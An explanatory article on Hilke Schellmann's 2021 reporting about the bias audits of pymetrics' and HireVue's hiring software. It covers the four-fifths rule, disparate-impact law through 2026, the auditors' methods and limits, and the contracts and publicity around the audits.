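# Hilke Schellmann's 2021 report on audits of hiring algorithms, and what the audits could not show

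## What Schellmann reported, and the rule the audits relied on

An algorithm audit is an examination of an automated system to answer stated questions, usually by people who did not build it. On 11 February 2021, *MIT Technology Review* published the journalist Hilke Schellmann's article "Auditors are testing hiring algorithms for bias, but there's no easy fix", about two audits of software that employers use to screen job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University had tested the software of pymetrics, a startup that uses machine learning to recommend candidates to employers. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) had reviewed HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments. Each vendor had commissioned the audit of its own product. Schellmann argued that such audits give an incomplete picture at best, and at worst give an auditor's approval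 to doubtful practices.

Schellmann is a reporter and a professor of journalism at New York University. Later in 2021, for the same magazine, she and Sheridan Wall tested two AI interview tools. One rated Schellmann's English six out of nine after she answered by reading aloud in German. Her book *The Algorithm* (2024) is about AI in hiring and at work.

Schellmann's argument starts from the word "audit", which has no fixed meaning when applied to algorithms. Accountants who audit a company's books follow published standards on what to examine and how to report it, but algorithm auditors had no such standards in 2021. One might run the vendor's code on test data, while another might read documents and interview staff. An employer who heard only that a tool had passed its audit could not tell which the auditor had done.

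Schellmann added that even a rigorous audit is narrow. The Northeastern team had access to pymetrics' source code and used it to answer a short list of questions, chiefly whether the software complied with the four-fifths rule, a legal rule of thumb. ORCAA's review covered less of HireVue's business. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), it concerned one hiring test for early-career candidates and left out the rest of the company's evaluation process.

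The argument ends with the point that a tool that satisfies the four-fifths rule may still be biased, and may still fail to pick the best candidates. The article's entry in We Count's Canadian catalogue of reading on AI and inclusion has a one-line summary that makes only these two points. An audit could settle one of them without addressing the other.

Schellmann also reported that Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis who writes on employment discrimination, praised the step of bringing in a third party at all. Kim's praise is compatible with Schellmann's thesis. The public learns more from a narrow outside check than from none, but it is a problem when a company describes the narrow check as a broad one. Twelve days after Schellmann's article, The Markup listed *MIT Technology Review*, Fast Company and VentureBeat as outlets that had criticized HireVue for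 mischaracterizing its audit. HireVue answered that it had been transparent, since anyone could read the report.

### Where the vendor's tool sits

Hiring has roughly four stages: sourcing applicants, screening them, interviewing them, and making the final selection. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains that employers have been keenest to automate screening because hiring is slow and expensive. Typically, the applicant applies to the employer, then follows a link to the vendor's platform to play games or answer questions. The vendor's software turns the responses into a score or recommendation, which the employer uses to decide whom to see next. A person may never review an applicant who falls below the cutoff.

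The applicant therefore deals with one company but is assessed by another company's model. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Burrows (2026) warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

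Federal guidance makes the "user" of a test, ordinarily the employer, responsible for keeping records and justifying the test. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to reassure buyers that the tool will not lead to lawsuits, and the obvious way to do this is to show a good result on the regulators' own measure.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of one of these traits. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job, and it does not require proof of intent.

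The second doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still held the requirements unlawful, reasoning that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

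Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case that reaches trial now goes through three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

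The distinction matters for hiring software because a vendor can leave race and sex out of a model's inputs, and so avoid the plainest kind of disparate treatment, while the remaining inputs still differ on average between groups. Any disparate impact will show only in the results. But correcting results by group also carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. A vendor that wants more even results takes less legal risk if it changes the model before using it on any applicants.

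### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set a working threshold for adverse impact. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the procedure passes, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the federal code (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not treat a higher ratio as such evidence.

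ORCAA's report on HireVue gives an example in which 75% of men and 70% of women pass. The impact ratio for women is 70 ÷ 75, or 0.93, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. In an invented example of a failure, 120 of 200 white applicants pass and 42 of 100 Black applicants do. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, so the ratio is 0.70 and the tool fails.

The ratio does not reflect how many people the percentages are based on. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Auditors therefore also run a significance test, which estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance if the tool passed people without regard to group.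 By convention, the gap counts as significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. The table shows the results of one such test, Fisher's exact test, for ORCAA's two rates with invented numbers of applicants, for the failing case above, and for a very small pool.

| Applicants who pass | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | How often luck alone gives so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 men, 70 of 100 women | 0.93 | passes | about half the time |
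| 7,500 of 10,000 men, 7,000 of 10,000 women | 0.93 | passes | less than once in a trillion |
| 120 of 200 white applicants, 42 of 100 Black applicants | 0.70 | fails | about once in 200 |
| 6 of 10 men, 4 of 10 women | 0.67 | fails | about two times in three |

The bottom row fails the rule because of two people, so little can be concluded from it. In the second row, the tool passes even though the gap is certainly real and 500 fewer women than men got through. Whether a gap of five percentage points is important in practice is a matter of judgment and can't be determined from either number.

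The ratio also compares only pass rates and ignores rejection rates. If a lenient tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool satisfies the rule, yet it rejects women at four times the rate of men. A strict tool that passed 5% of men and 3.5% of women would fail the rule, although the difference is 1.5 percentage points.

The Guidelines are also limited in scope. They call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, but not by combinations of the two, such as Black women, a gap that Kim raised with Schellmann. They do not apply to age or disability discrimination. The agencies look first at the total selection process for a job, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine its components. A screening tool with a poor ratio can therefore go unexamined when later stages even out the result.

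Schellmann's point about the best candidates follows from how the EEOC text links adverse impact to validation. A procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with a study that ties it to the job. The study may show that scores predict performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures traits important for doing the work well. The agencies do not normally expect a validity study if there is no adverse impact. Given enough applicants, a tool that chose among them by coin toss would have impact ratios very close to 1, so its employer would not normally be expected to show that it chose well. An audit confined to the four-fifths rule would not test that either.

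### The rule's standing in late 2026

The federal government now opposes the doctrine behind the rule. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, rejected disparate-impact liability where it creates a presumption of discrimination from unequal outcomes that is almost impossible to rebut. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* describes a legal opinion dated 9 June 2026 as a step in carrying out that order. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had requested the opinion in February.

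The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) acknowledges that the Guidelines are "still in effect today" but concludes that they are unconstitutional. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who are liable for disparities alone will start making decisions by race to avoid them. It would keep disparate impact only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Under its reading, aptitude tests and other selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and must produce an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. Someone rejected by a proprietary model would find it hard to produce that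 alternative, because the vendor holds most of the evidence about alternatives.

Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies have disputed the opinion. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* that they object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote for himself alone, and that it ignores how the majority reconciled the two doctrines. They also reject the presumption that selection procedures are job-related. That presumption would largely settle whether a screening device measures what the job requires, a question Burrows regards as central to the Civil Rights Act.

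The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a statute. Federal enforcement is declining, but private and state-law claims remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. It projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts from January 2027, and a separate, slower proposal to end the record-keeping duties, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By late October the rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On the projected timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's Guidelines until January 2027. The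 Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has already removed the Guidelines from its own regulations, with effect from 31 July.

Rescission would change less for a private employer than it might seem. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026), so the four-fifths rule only ever stated how the agencies would read the evidence. An employer whose screening tool has an adverse impact could still be sued, and would no longer have the official method for defending the tool. Courts may continue to treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, though the National Law Review considers that an open question. Meanwhile, some states and cities are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. A disparate-impact case was on its way to the Supreme Court by late October 2026, and Law360's *Employment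 Authority* expected that it might also affect employment law.

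## How the Northeastern team tested pymetrics

Pymetrics sold employers models that scored applicants on how they played a set of short online games. In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern, led by Christo Wilson, set out to check one claim, that every model pymetrics released satisfied the four-fifths rule for sex and for race or ethnicity.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, reports the full results. At the company's request, the team removed the section on model training from the public version. The best public description of the software is therefore in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), a March 2021 conference paper that the team wrote with pymetrics employees.

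### How pymetrics built a model

Normally pymetrics built each model for one role at one client. A pymetrics job analyst first asked the client what the work involved and how it measured performance. The client then had some of its strong performers in that role, usually 50 to 100, play the games. Their results formed the "in group", the examples of what the model should look for. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that pymetrics had put into use, a client influences its model mainly by choosing these employees.

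Pymetrics adapted its twelve core games from psychology experiments. Nobody wins or loses them. Pymetrics records how a person plays and uses the record to estimate traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and altruism. Each game yields several numbers, known in machine learning as features. The Balloons game yielded 13, and the code the auditors examined used 64 in all.

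For comparison, pymetrics drew an "out group" from its database of past players, choosing people who resembled likely applicants. Nobody had rated these people at the job in question, and some might have done it well. The model learned to distinguish the client's strong employees from a general pool of players, not from weak employees.

The learning method was a support vector machine, which represents each player as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. An applicant's score depends on which side of the boundary they fall and how far they are from it. The method suits cases like this one, with few features and very few examples of the people the client wants.

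Pymetrics used a third set of players, the "bias group", only for testing. It typically held more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race or ethnicity, and pymetrics balanced it so that each demographic group had an equal share. A model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on this set before release.

The ratio depends on the cutoff. By default, pymetrics labelled applicants who scored below the 50th percentile "Not Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th "Recommended", and those above the 70th "Highly Recommended". The company therefore tested each model at both cutoffs. In an invented example, a model passes 55% of one group and 45% of another at the 50th percentile, a ratio of 0.82, which is high enough. At the 70th percentile, the same model might pass 34% and 26%, a ratio of 0.76, and pymetrics would have to reject it.

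To meet the standard, the software searched for a combination of features that predicted well and produced a small gap between groups. If one game sharply separated men from women, for example, a model that ignored some of that game's features might have a better ratio and be almost as accurate. The search kept a few promising combinations at each step and built on those, since trying every combination of 64 features would take far too long. If it found nothing acceptable, the job analyst went back to the client to redefine the role or choose different employees. If that failed too, pymetrics released no model.

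### What the auditors could see

Researchers usually distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own staff, from external audits, done by outsiders without special access. Wilson's team were outsiders with access to private code, so they called their work a cooperative audit. On its Northeastern University page, *Algorithm Audits*, the group uses "permissionless" for the opposite case, testing a system without the company's consent. Others have since adopted the term "cooperative audit." *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) lists such audits as a separate class between internal and external ones.

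The team spent a day with pymetrics employees, remotely because of the pandemic, and received the source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks. A notebook is a document that contains code and its results, and pymetrics's data scientists worked through one each time they built a model.

One of the eight was a blank template, and the other seven came from finished client projects. Pymetrics picked five of those at random from the previous six months and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test. Only the seventh came with the data behind the model, and the team spent most of its time on it. After the analysis, the team watched a data scientist build, test and release a model, and saw the same code and process.

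All of this material came from pymetrics, and the auditors acknowledged that they were assuming good faith. The live demonstration partly checked that assumption. It would have exposed an outdated or doctored copy of the code, but it could not show whether a data scientist worked the same way when unobserved.

The team did not tell pymetrics which tests it planned. It asked only general questions at the first meeting and gave no reasons when it later needed technical help or more data. But the work plan in Northeastern University's March 2020 contract with pymetrics had already set the 0.8 ratio as the standard and provided for experiments with artificial training data, such as a sample made up entirely of white men. The plan did not mention missing data, so pymetrics had less warning of that study than of the others.

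### The code and the demographic data

The auditors first read the code to check whether it calculated the impact ratio as the company's documents described. They did this for all seven groups that pymetrics tracked: men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and multiracial players. The code was correct. It also displayed the results to the data scientist several times during model building.

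The team also checked whether the models used demographic data as an input, and found that they did not. The data on the in group and out group contained no information on race or sex, and no obvious substitute such as a postal code. Demographic data still affected which model a client received, because pymetrics judged candidate models by their results on the bias group. But it made that correction before the model scored any applicant, which carries less legal risk after *Ricci* than making it afterward.

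The remaining inputs did differ between groups. Men and women in the bias group differed significantly on 19 of the 64 features by one statistical test and on 30 by another. Comparing every pair of racial and ethnic groups on every feature took 640 comparisons, and between 112 and 214 of them showed a significant difference.

### Attempts to get a biased model through

For the third question, the auditors played the part of a dishonest client. They assumed that the client could supply any in group, of any size and with any pattern of play. It might send only white men, for instance, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as coming from 50 people. The client would be trying to get pymetrics to unknowingly approve a model that reproduced the client's existing workforce.

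None of the attacks worked. With some of the manipulated data, the search found no model that met the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. With the rest, it found a model that met the rule, so those attacks failed too. The client controlled only the in group, but the model had to meet the rule on the bias group, which pymetrics chose.

The auditors considered their imaginary client unrealistically powerful, since a real one would have to train people to play in particular ways and also deceive the job analyst. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence about this one kind of attack. But a model that passed after such an attack would still have been trained on bad examples, and might choose poorly within each group.

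### Human error

A pymetrics employee could bypass the bias test more easily than a client could. A data scientist could use the notebook to train a model, skip the test and upload the model for use. The company's servers did not retest uploaded models, because pymetrics assumed its data scientists were trustworthy.

Pymetrics relied on a manual review before releasing a model. The data scientist completed a checklist of more than 100 questions about where the data came from, how accurate the model was and what share of each group it passed. They had to copy the key figures in by hand and explain in writing any significant departure from the standard process. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist, so releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people.

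Wilson and colleagues judged that this review gave reasonable assurance against both carelessness and malice. They thought it would be extremely difficult to prevent misuse within the notebook because data scientists needed so much freedom. They assessed the design of the review but reported no test of how carefully employees followed it. The software enforced the four-fifths rule only when data scientists used it as intended; otherwise, enforcement depended on the checklist and the second reviewer.

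### Missing data

The fifth question was whether the way pymetrics prepared its data could make the bias test misleading. The team concentrated on missing values, which occur when players skip a game, abandon it halfway or lose their connection. By default, pymetrics dropped anyone who had missed more than two games and filled each remaining gap with the median for that feature across all players.

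Filling missing values with the overall median could hide a real difference between groups. If one group tends to score low on a feature and also has more missing values, this moves its scores toward the middle, and the model may then seem to treat the groups more evenly than it would with complete data.

Both conditions held to some degree among the 10,786 players in the bias group. Most players had complete results for any given game, but Black players were missing more values than others, and the pattern of their missing values differed significantly from every other racial or ethnic group's. The groups also played the games differently.

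To see how well the median worked, the auditors kept only the 8,120 players with no gaps, so that they knew every true value. They then deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random and filled the gaps by seven methods. One used the median, and the other six predicted each missing value from the player's other results or from those of similar players. For each method, the team counted the features whose values after filling differed significantly from the true ones. A method based on decision trees came closest to the true values, and the median did worst.

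Real gaps are less random than the ones in the experiment. A player who is missing any results from a game is usually missing most or all of them, which leaves less information for the more sophisticated methods to use. The experiment may therefore overstate how much better those methods would do in practice.

The next test avoided that problem. The auditors took the model that pymetrics had chosen for the client and reran the bias test on the full bias group, filling the actual gaps with each of the seven methods. The results barely changed, and with every method the model met the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, well past the two cutoffs that pymetrics checked. Filling gaps with the median was inaccurate, but it did not change whether this model passed.

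The team also trained new models on data filled by the other methods, to see whether pymetrics could have done better. Its two accounts of the results differ. In the audit report, the model based on decision trees was the "fairest" overall, with a clearly higher impact ratio at the 80th percentile, but it identified 68% of the client's strong employees, against 75% for the original. A model based on a method called extra trees identified 77% and had impact ratios similar to the original's, and the auditors suggested that this method might be the best choice. In the conference paper, Wilson and colleagues wrote that they had found no alternative that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they left out the figures.

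The differences are small, and the auditors warned that they might not hold for other clients' data. Still, someone who read only the paper would not learn that the team had found a fairer model for pymetrics to consider.

### What "passed" covered

The auditors wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit", subject to the limits they had listed. They meant that the code carried out the process pymetrics described, and that the resulting models met the four-fifths rule for sex and for race or ethnicity.

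The evidence is stronger for the first part than for the second. The team read the code and found it largely the same across the notebooks. It had the data to rerun the bias test for only one model, while pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020. Reading the code makes up for much of the missing data, because the same code should apply the same test each time, but the team couldn't learn from it how the other models scored.

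Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents the audit as an example of accountability done well. For Kun, accountability requires that someone can demand information about a system, discuss it with those responsible and impose a sanction. The auditors obtained the information, but Kun notes that they reached their judgment without a discussion stage and that the only sanction was publication of the results. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits, cites the pymetrics audit as a case in which a contract restricted how much the auditors could share.

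Before work began, the team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the definition of fairness, the impact ratio as the measure, or the company's practice of testing for bias after training a model. It also accepted the seven demographic groups and agreed not to examine intersectional groups, such as Black women. The reason given in the audit report is that the EEOC does not treat such combinations as protected categories. According to the paper, pymetrics had been interested in studying them, but there was concern that a client who accepted a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might face a legal challenge.

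The auditors did not examine validity, meaning whether the games measured the intended traits and whether those traits mattered for the job, because they did not consider themselves qualified to judge it. In HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), Wilson explained that the games came from cognitive science and said, "I'm not a cognitive scientist." The company had shown his team a confidential presentation of its validation results, and the team urged it to publish them. The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, told HR Brew that a validation study was under review at a journal.

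The audit also did not cover customized models. For a particular client, pymetrics might add or remove features, change which groups it tested, or replace the four-fifths rule with another criterion. One of the seven completed notebooks had heavy changes of this kind. An employer relying on the audit would need to know whether its own model was standard.

The auditors also did not check models already in use. This matters because, as they acknowledged, a model that passes on the bias group may fail on real applicants if the two groups differ. The bias group included only past players who had come to pymetrics through its earlier clients and had agreed to answer the demographic survey.

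Pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players completed the survey, and an internal study using data from four clients found no link between people's demographic group and their willingness to answer. The players came from 191 countries, with about 40% from the United States. But the auditors could not establish that the bias group resembled the applicants for any given job.

They answered that pymetrics said it retested each model on its real applicants and replaced any that failed. The work plan had called for a walk-through of the review usually held after a model had been live for 12 months. But the audit report lists the annual retesting among the things the team did not audit, so the team was relying on the company's statement that this safeguard against an unrepresentative bias group was in place.

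## The HireVue audit, and who paid for both audits

ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, relied on its client's word much more than the Northeastern team did. Its founder, Cathy O'Neil, is a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a critical book about algorithmic decision-making. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 and dated its eight-page report 15 December.

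ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's software, pre-built assessments for early-career hires, including students on college campuses. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms turned the results into scores for eight competencies, including communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. The highest-scoring candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-scoring were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

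### How ORCAA worked

ORCAA described its audit as "an extended conversation" in four steps. It first defined the use case and read background documents from HireVue, then asked stakeholders how the algorithm could fail and what a failure would mean for them. The stakeholders included HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, one of its clients, and a researcher on AI fairness. Integrate Advisors represented neuro-atypical candidates, and Jopwell and re:work represented minority candidates. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that ORCAA had also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA listed organizations representing candidates rather than candidates themselves.

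In the third step, ORCAA entered the stakeholders and their concerns in a grid, which it calls an Ethical Matrix. The same problem can affect stakeholders differently, as when a gap in scores between ethnic groups is unfair to applicants and a legal risk to the employer. ORCAA and HireVue went through the grid together, looking for any concern that would be a "dealbreaker" for someone. Finally, they listed tasks for each of the most pressing concerns.

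Interviews can uncover problems that a code review would miss, such as a candidate with a speech disorder finding it disconcerting to record a video. But interviews can't show whether the software calculates an impact ratio correctly, which the Northeastern team checked by reading the code. ORCAA examined neither HireVue's code nor its training data, according to The Markup. Zuloaga told HR Brew that ORCAA had asked for several specific analyses of the data and models, and that HireVue's scientists had supplied them all. By her account, HireVue didn't limit ORCAA's access, but it did produce the analyses that ORCAA reviewed.

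### What ORCAA found

ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It described how HireVue tested each model's impact ratio and the statistical significance of any gap, both before release and during use. HireVue withheld an assessment if the gap was both large and statistically significant. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue advised clients not to use the assessment to reject candidates. HireVue ran these tests for age as well as for sex, race and ethnicity, although the federal Guidelines do not apply to age.

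The report contains no selection rates or impact ratios for the assessment ORCAA audited. ORCAA nevertheless wrote that HireVue ensures "every assessment" meets the main legal standard. This is a broad claim to make after studying one use case, and ORCAA supported it only by describing HireVue's procedure.

The most concrete finding concerns videos that HireVue's software set aside for a person to score because they had too little content, for example when the candidate was inaudible or barely spoke. HireVue had introduced this step, which it called "thresholding", because scoring such answers by algorithm might disadvantage some groups. It affected about 5% of all videos. An analysis that HireVue ran because of the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know".

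HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in how often videos went to a human reviewer, but it also removed the safeguard of human review. Candidates may have been no better off, because an algorithm might score "I don't know" lower than a person would. ORCAA did not report how these candidates' scores changed or the size of the original gap. HireVue was also considering a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?", which would at least give candidates another chance to answer.

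An impact ratio based on completed assessments would miss candidates who never finished one. HireVue's past data suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through, and the company had no data on people who gave up before starting. HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

ORCAA listed 20 steps to address these and other concerns. HireVue had taken or begun six of them before the audit, including its routine bias tests, and had completed four since. Five were in progress and five were planned. ORCAA took HireVue's word for all of this and did not verify the changes.

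It also stated that the audit was not comprehensive and did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue designs around a client's goals, such as sales or staff retention. The audit examined validity only where it was relevant to fairness, by testing whether the models predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. The models did, but human reviewers can be wrong about who will do a job well.

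ORCAA ended by praising HireVue for choosing to be audited, and called that choice evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias". The choice is weak evidence, since a company that only wanted good publicity might do the same.

### The announcement

HireVue (2021) announced the results in a press release on 12 January, quoting the finding that the assessments "work as advertised" and calling the early-career assessment "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" example because there is more to learn from hard cases. In *Industry leadership*, posted on the company's blog the same day, Zuloaga (2021) described the assessment as both "representative" and "complex and challenging".

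The press release identified the use case, but it omitted ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive and the fact that custom assessments were excluded. That exclusion was important because HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company's clients had "thousands of customized models" that were not interchangeable. An audit of one pre-built assessment reveals little about those models. According to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), HireVue also said the audit showed that its software did not harbor bias, a claim ORCAA had not made.

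In a Fast Company article, Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Low (2021) reposted the article in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*. Engler objected that the audit had left out the assessments critics had attacked, those that used facial analysis or predicted job performance. He wrote that he could not quote the report because he had to agree not to share it in any way in order to download it. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* also reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the document.

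Others in the auditing business were also unhappy. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing material and was undermining the whole field.

Parker rejected the charge and told VentureBeat that he was proud of the outcome. Zuloaga told The Markup that the use case had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most HireVue candidates took. She also said that HireVue had been open to a broader audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case. Engler believed instead that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. The published report does not show which account is correct, and O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

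The critics have the better argument about the word "representative". HireVue gave no figures for the overlap, and its auditor had explicitly declined to call the case representative. HireVue's claim to transparency is stronger, because it released the full report with its caveats. But if readers had to promise not to share the report, they could not easily show anyone else where the press release differed from it.

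Kahn (2021) was kinder to HireVue in the Fortune article *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*. He conceded that damage control might have been part of the motive, but he considered HireVue a pioneer and thought other businesses should follow its example.

### Facial analysis

HireVue's press release also announced that the company had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. Its software had scored candidates partly on how their faces moved as they spoke. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). The same year, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis.

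SHRM dates HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis to March 2020, before ORCAA began work, so the audit did not cause it. HireVue also described the two announcements as independent, but they came out together, and a casual reader could easily have thought the audit led to the removal. Older models kept using facial analysis until their next annual review, so some candidates were still subject to it in 2021. HireVue also continued to analyze speech and intonation, as EPIC pointed out.

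The company's figures suggest that it gave up little. In 2019 a HireVue executive said that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score, according to VentureBeat. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data added only about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Both statements could be true. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's faces and words tend to align, so a model might give weight to the face yet predict almost as well from words alone.

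### The pymetrics contract

ORCAA's report contains no fee or contract terms. The Northeastern team published its contract, so outsiders can check what the client was entitled to.

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 for a project that ran from 26 March to 31 July 2020. The money went to the university as a grant, and the auditors did not work as independent contractors. Pymetrics owed a third on signing, a third on 30 April, and the rest within 30 days of the project's end, regardless of the result.

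Wilson and colleagues wrote in the summary of their audit report that pymetrics made all payments "up-front", but in a later section they described instalments over the summer, all paid before the team delivered its findings. The later description fits the contract better. It is also slightly less reassuring, because an auditor waiting for the last third of a fee has a reason to keep the client happy.

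The payment terms did not rule this out. The last instalment could arrive up to a month after the project ended, and the work plan called for a meeting about the main findings once the research was complete. The auditors were protected because, by their account, they had been paid in full before pymetrics saw the findings. Pymetrics could also end the contract, but only with 90 days' notice, so notice given after 2 May would not have stopped the project before its scheduled end.

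Pymetrics had 30 days to review any report or paper before publication, plus up to 30 more if it wanted to file for a patent. It could require the team to remove proprietary information, including source code, data and know-how, but could not otherwise edit the text or prevent publication. Pymetrics used this right to have the section on model training removed from the public report. The contract left it to pymetrics to identify the proprietary passages, which gave the company some discretion.

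If the auditors found a problem, pymetrics could start fixing it during the review period and have its efforts described in the report. Wilson and colleagues modelled this on cybersecurity, where researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The comparison is imperfect because early news of a security flaw helps attackers, while the main beneficiaries of learning early about a biased hiring model would be the applicants it had rejected.

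A clause required both parties to describe their relationship accurately in public, but it did not cover how pymetrics summarized the findings. HireVue had gone wrong in how it summarized the findings of its own audit.

Wilson also signed Pymetrics' *Non-Competition Agreement*, which lasted for six months after the project and, according to Northeastern University's page on the audit, barred him from taking a job with a competitor. The agreement protected the company's secrets but did little for the auditor's independence. The university also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end and could not use it for anything else, even a continuation of the same work. If someone later questioned the results, the auditors would have needed the company's permission to examine the data again.

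### Shared authorship

After the audit, the two sides agreed to write the conference paper together. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including Frida Polli, the company's chief executive, and Kelly Trindel, its representative under the contract. Wilson and colleagues wrote in a footnote that pymetrics had helped with the paper's background, design and discussion, but "did not materially author nor alter" the methods or findings of the audit.

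If so, the auditors themselves decided to leave out the detailed results for the alternative models they had trained. They gave brevity as the reason. The company's influence is more likely in the discussion, where the paper defends not testing intersectional groups by pointing to the legal risk for clients. Readers cannot tell whether that argument came from the auditors or from the company, which benefited from the decision.

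### Should auditors take the client's money?

Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that payment raised legitimate concerns about their objectivity. They accepted it because they thought free audits would set a bad precedent. Few academics or journalists can afford to work unpaid, and neutral funding from governments or foundations is not always available. If the public trusted only unpaid audits, there would be very few auditors. Graduate students also did some of the work, and the team thought it would be exploitative not to pay them.

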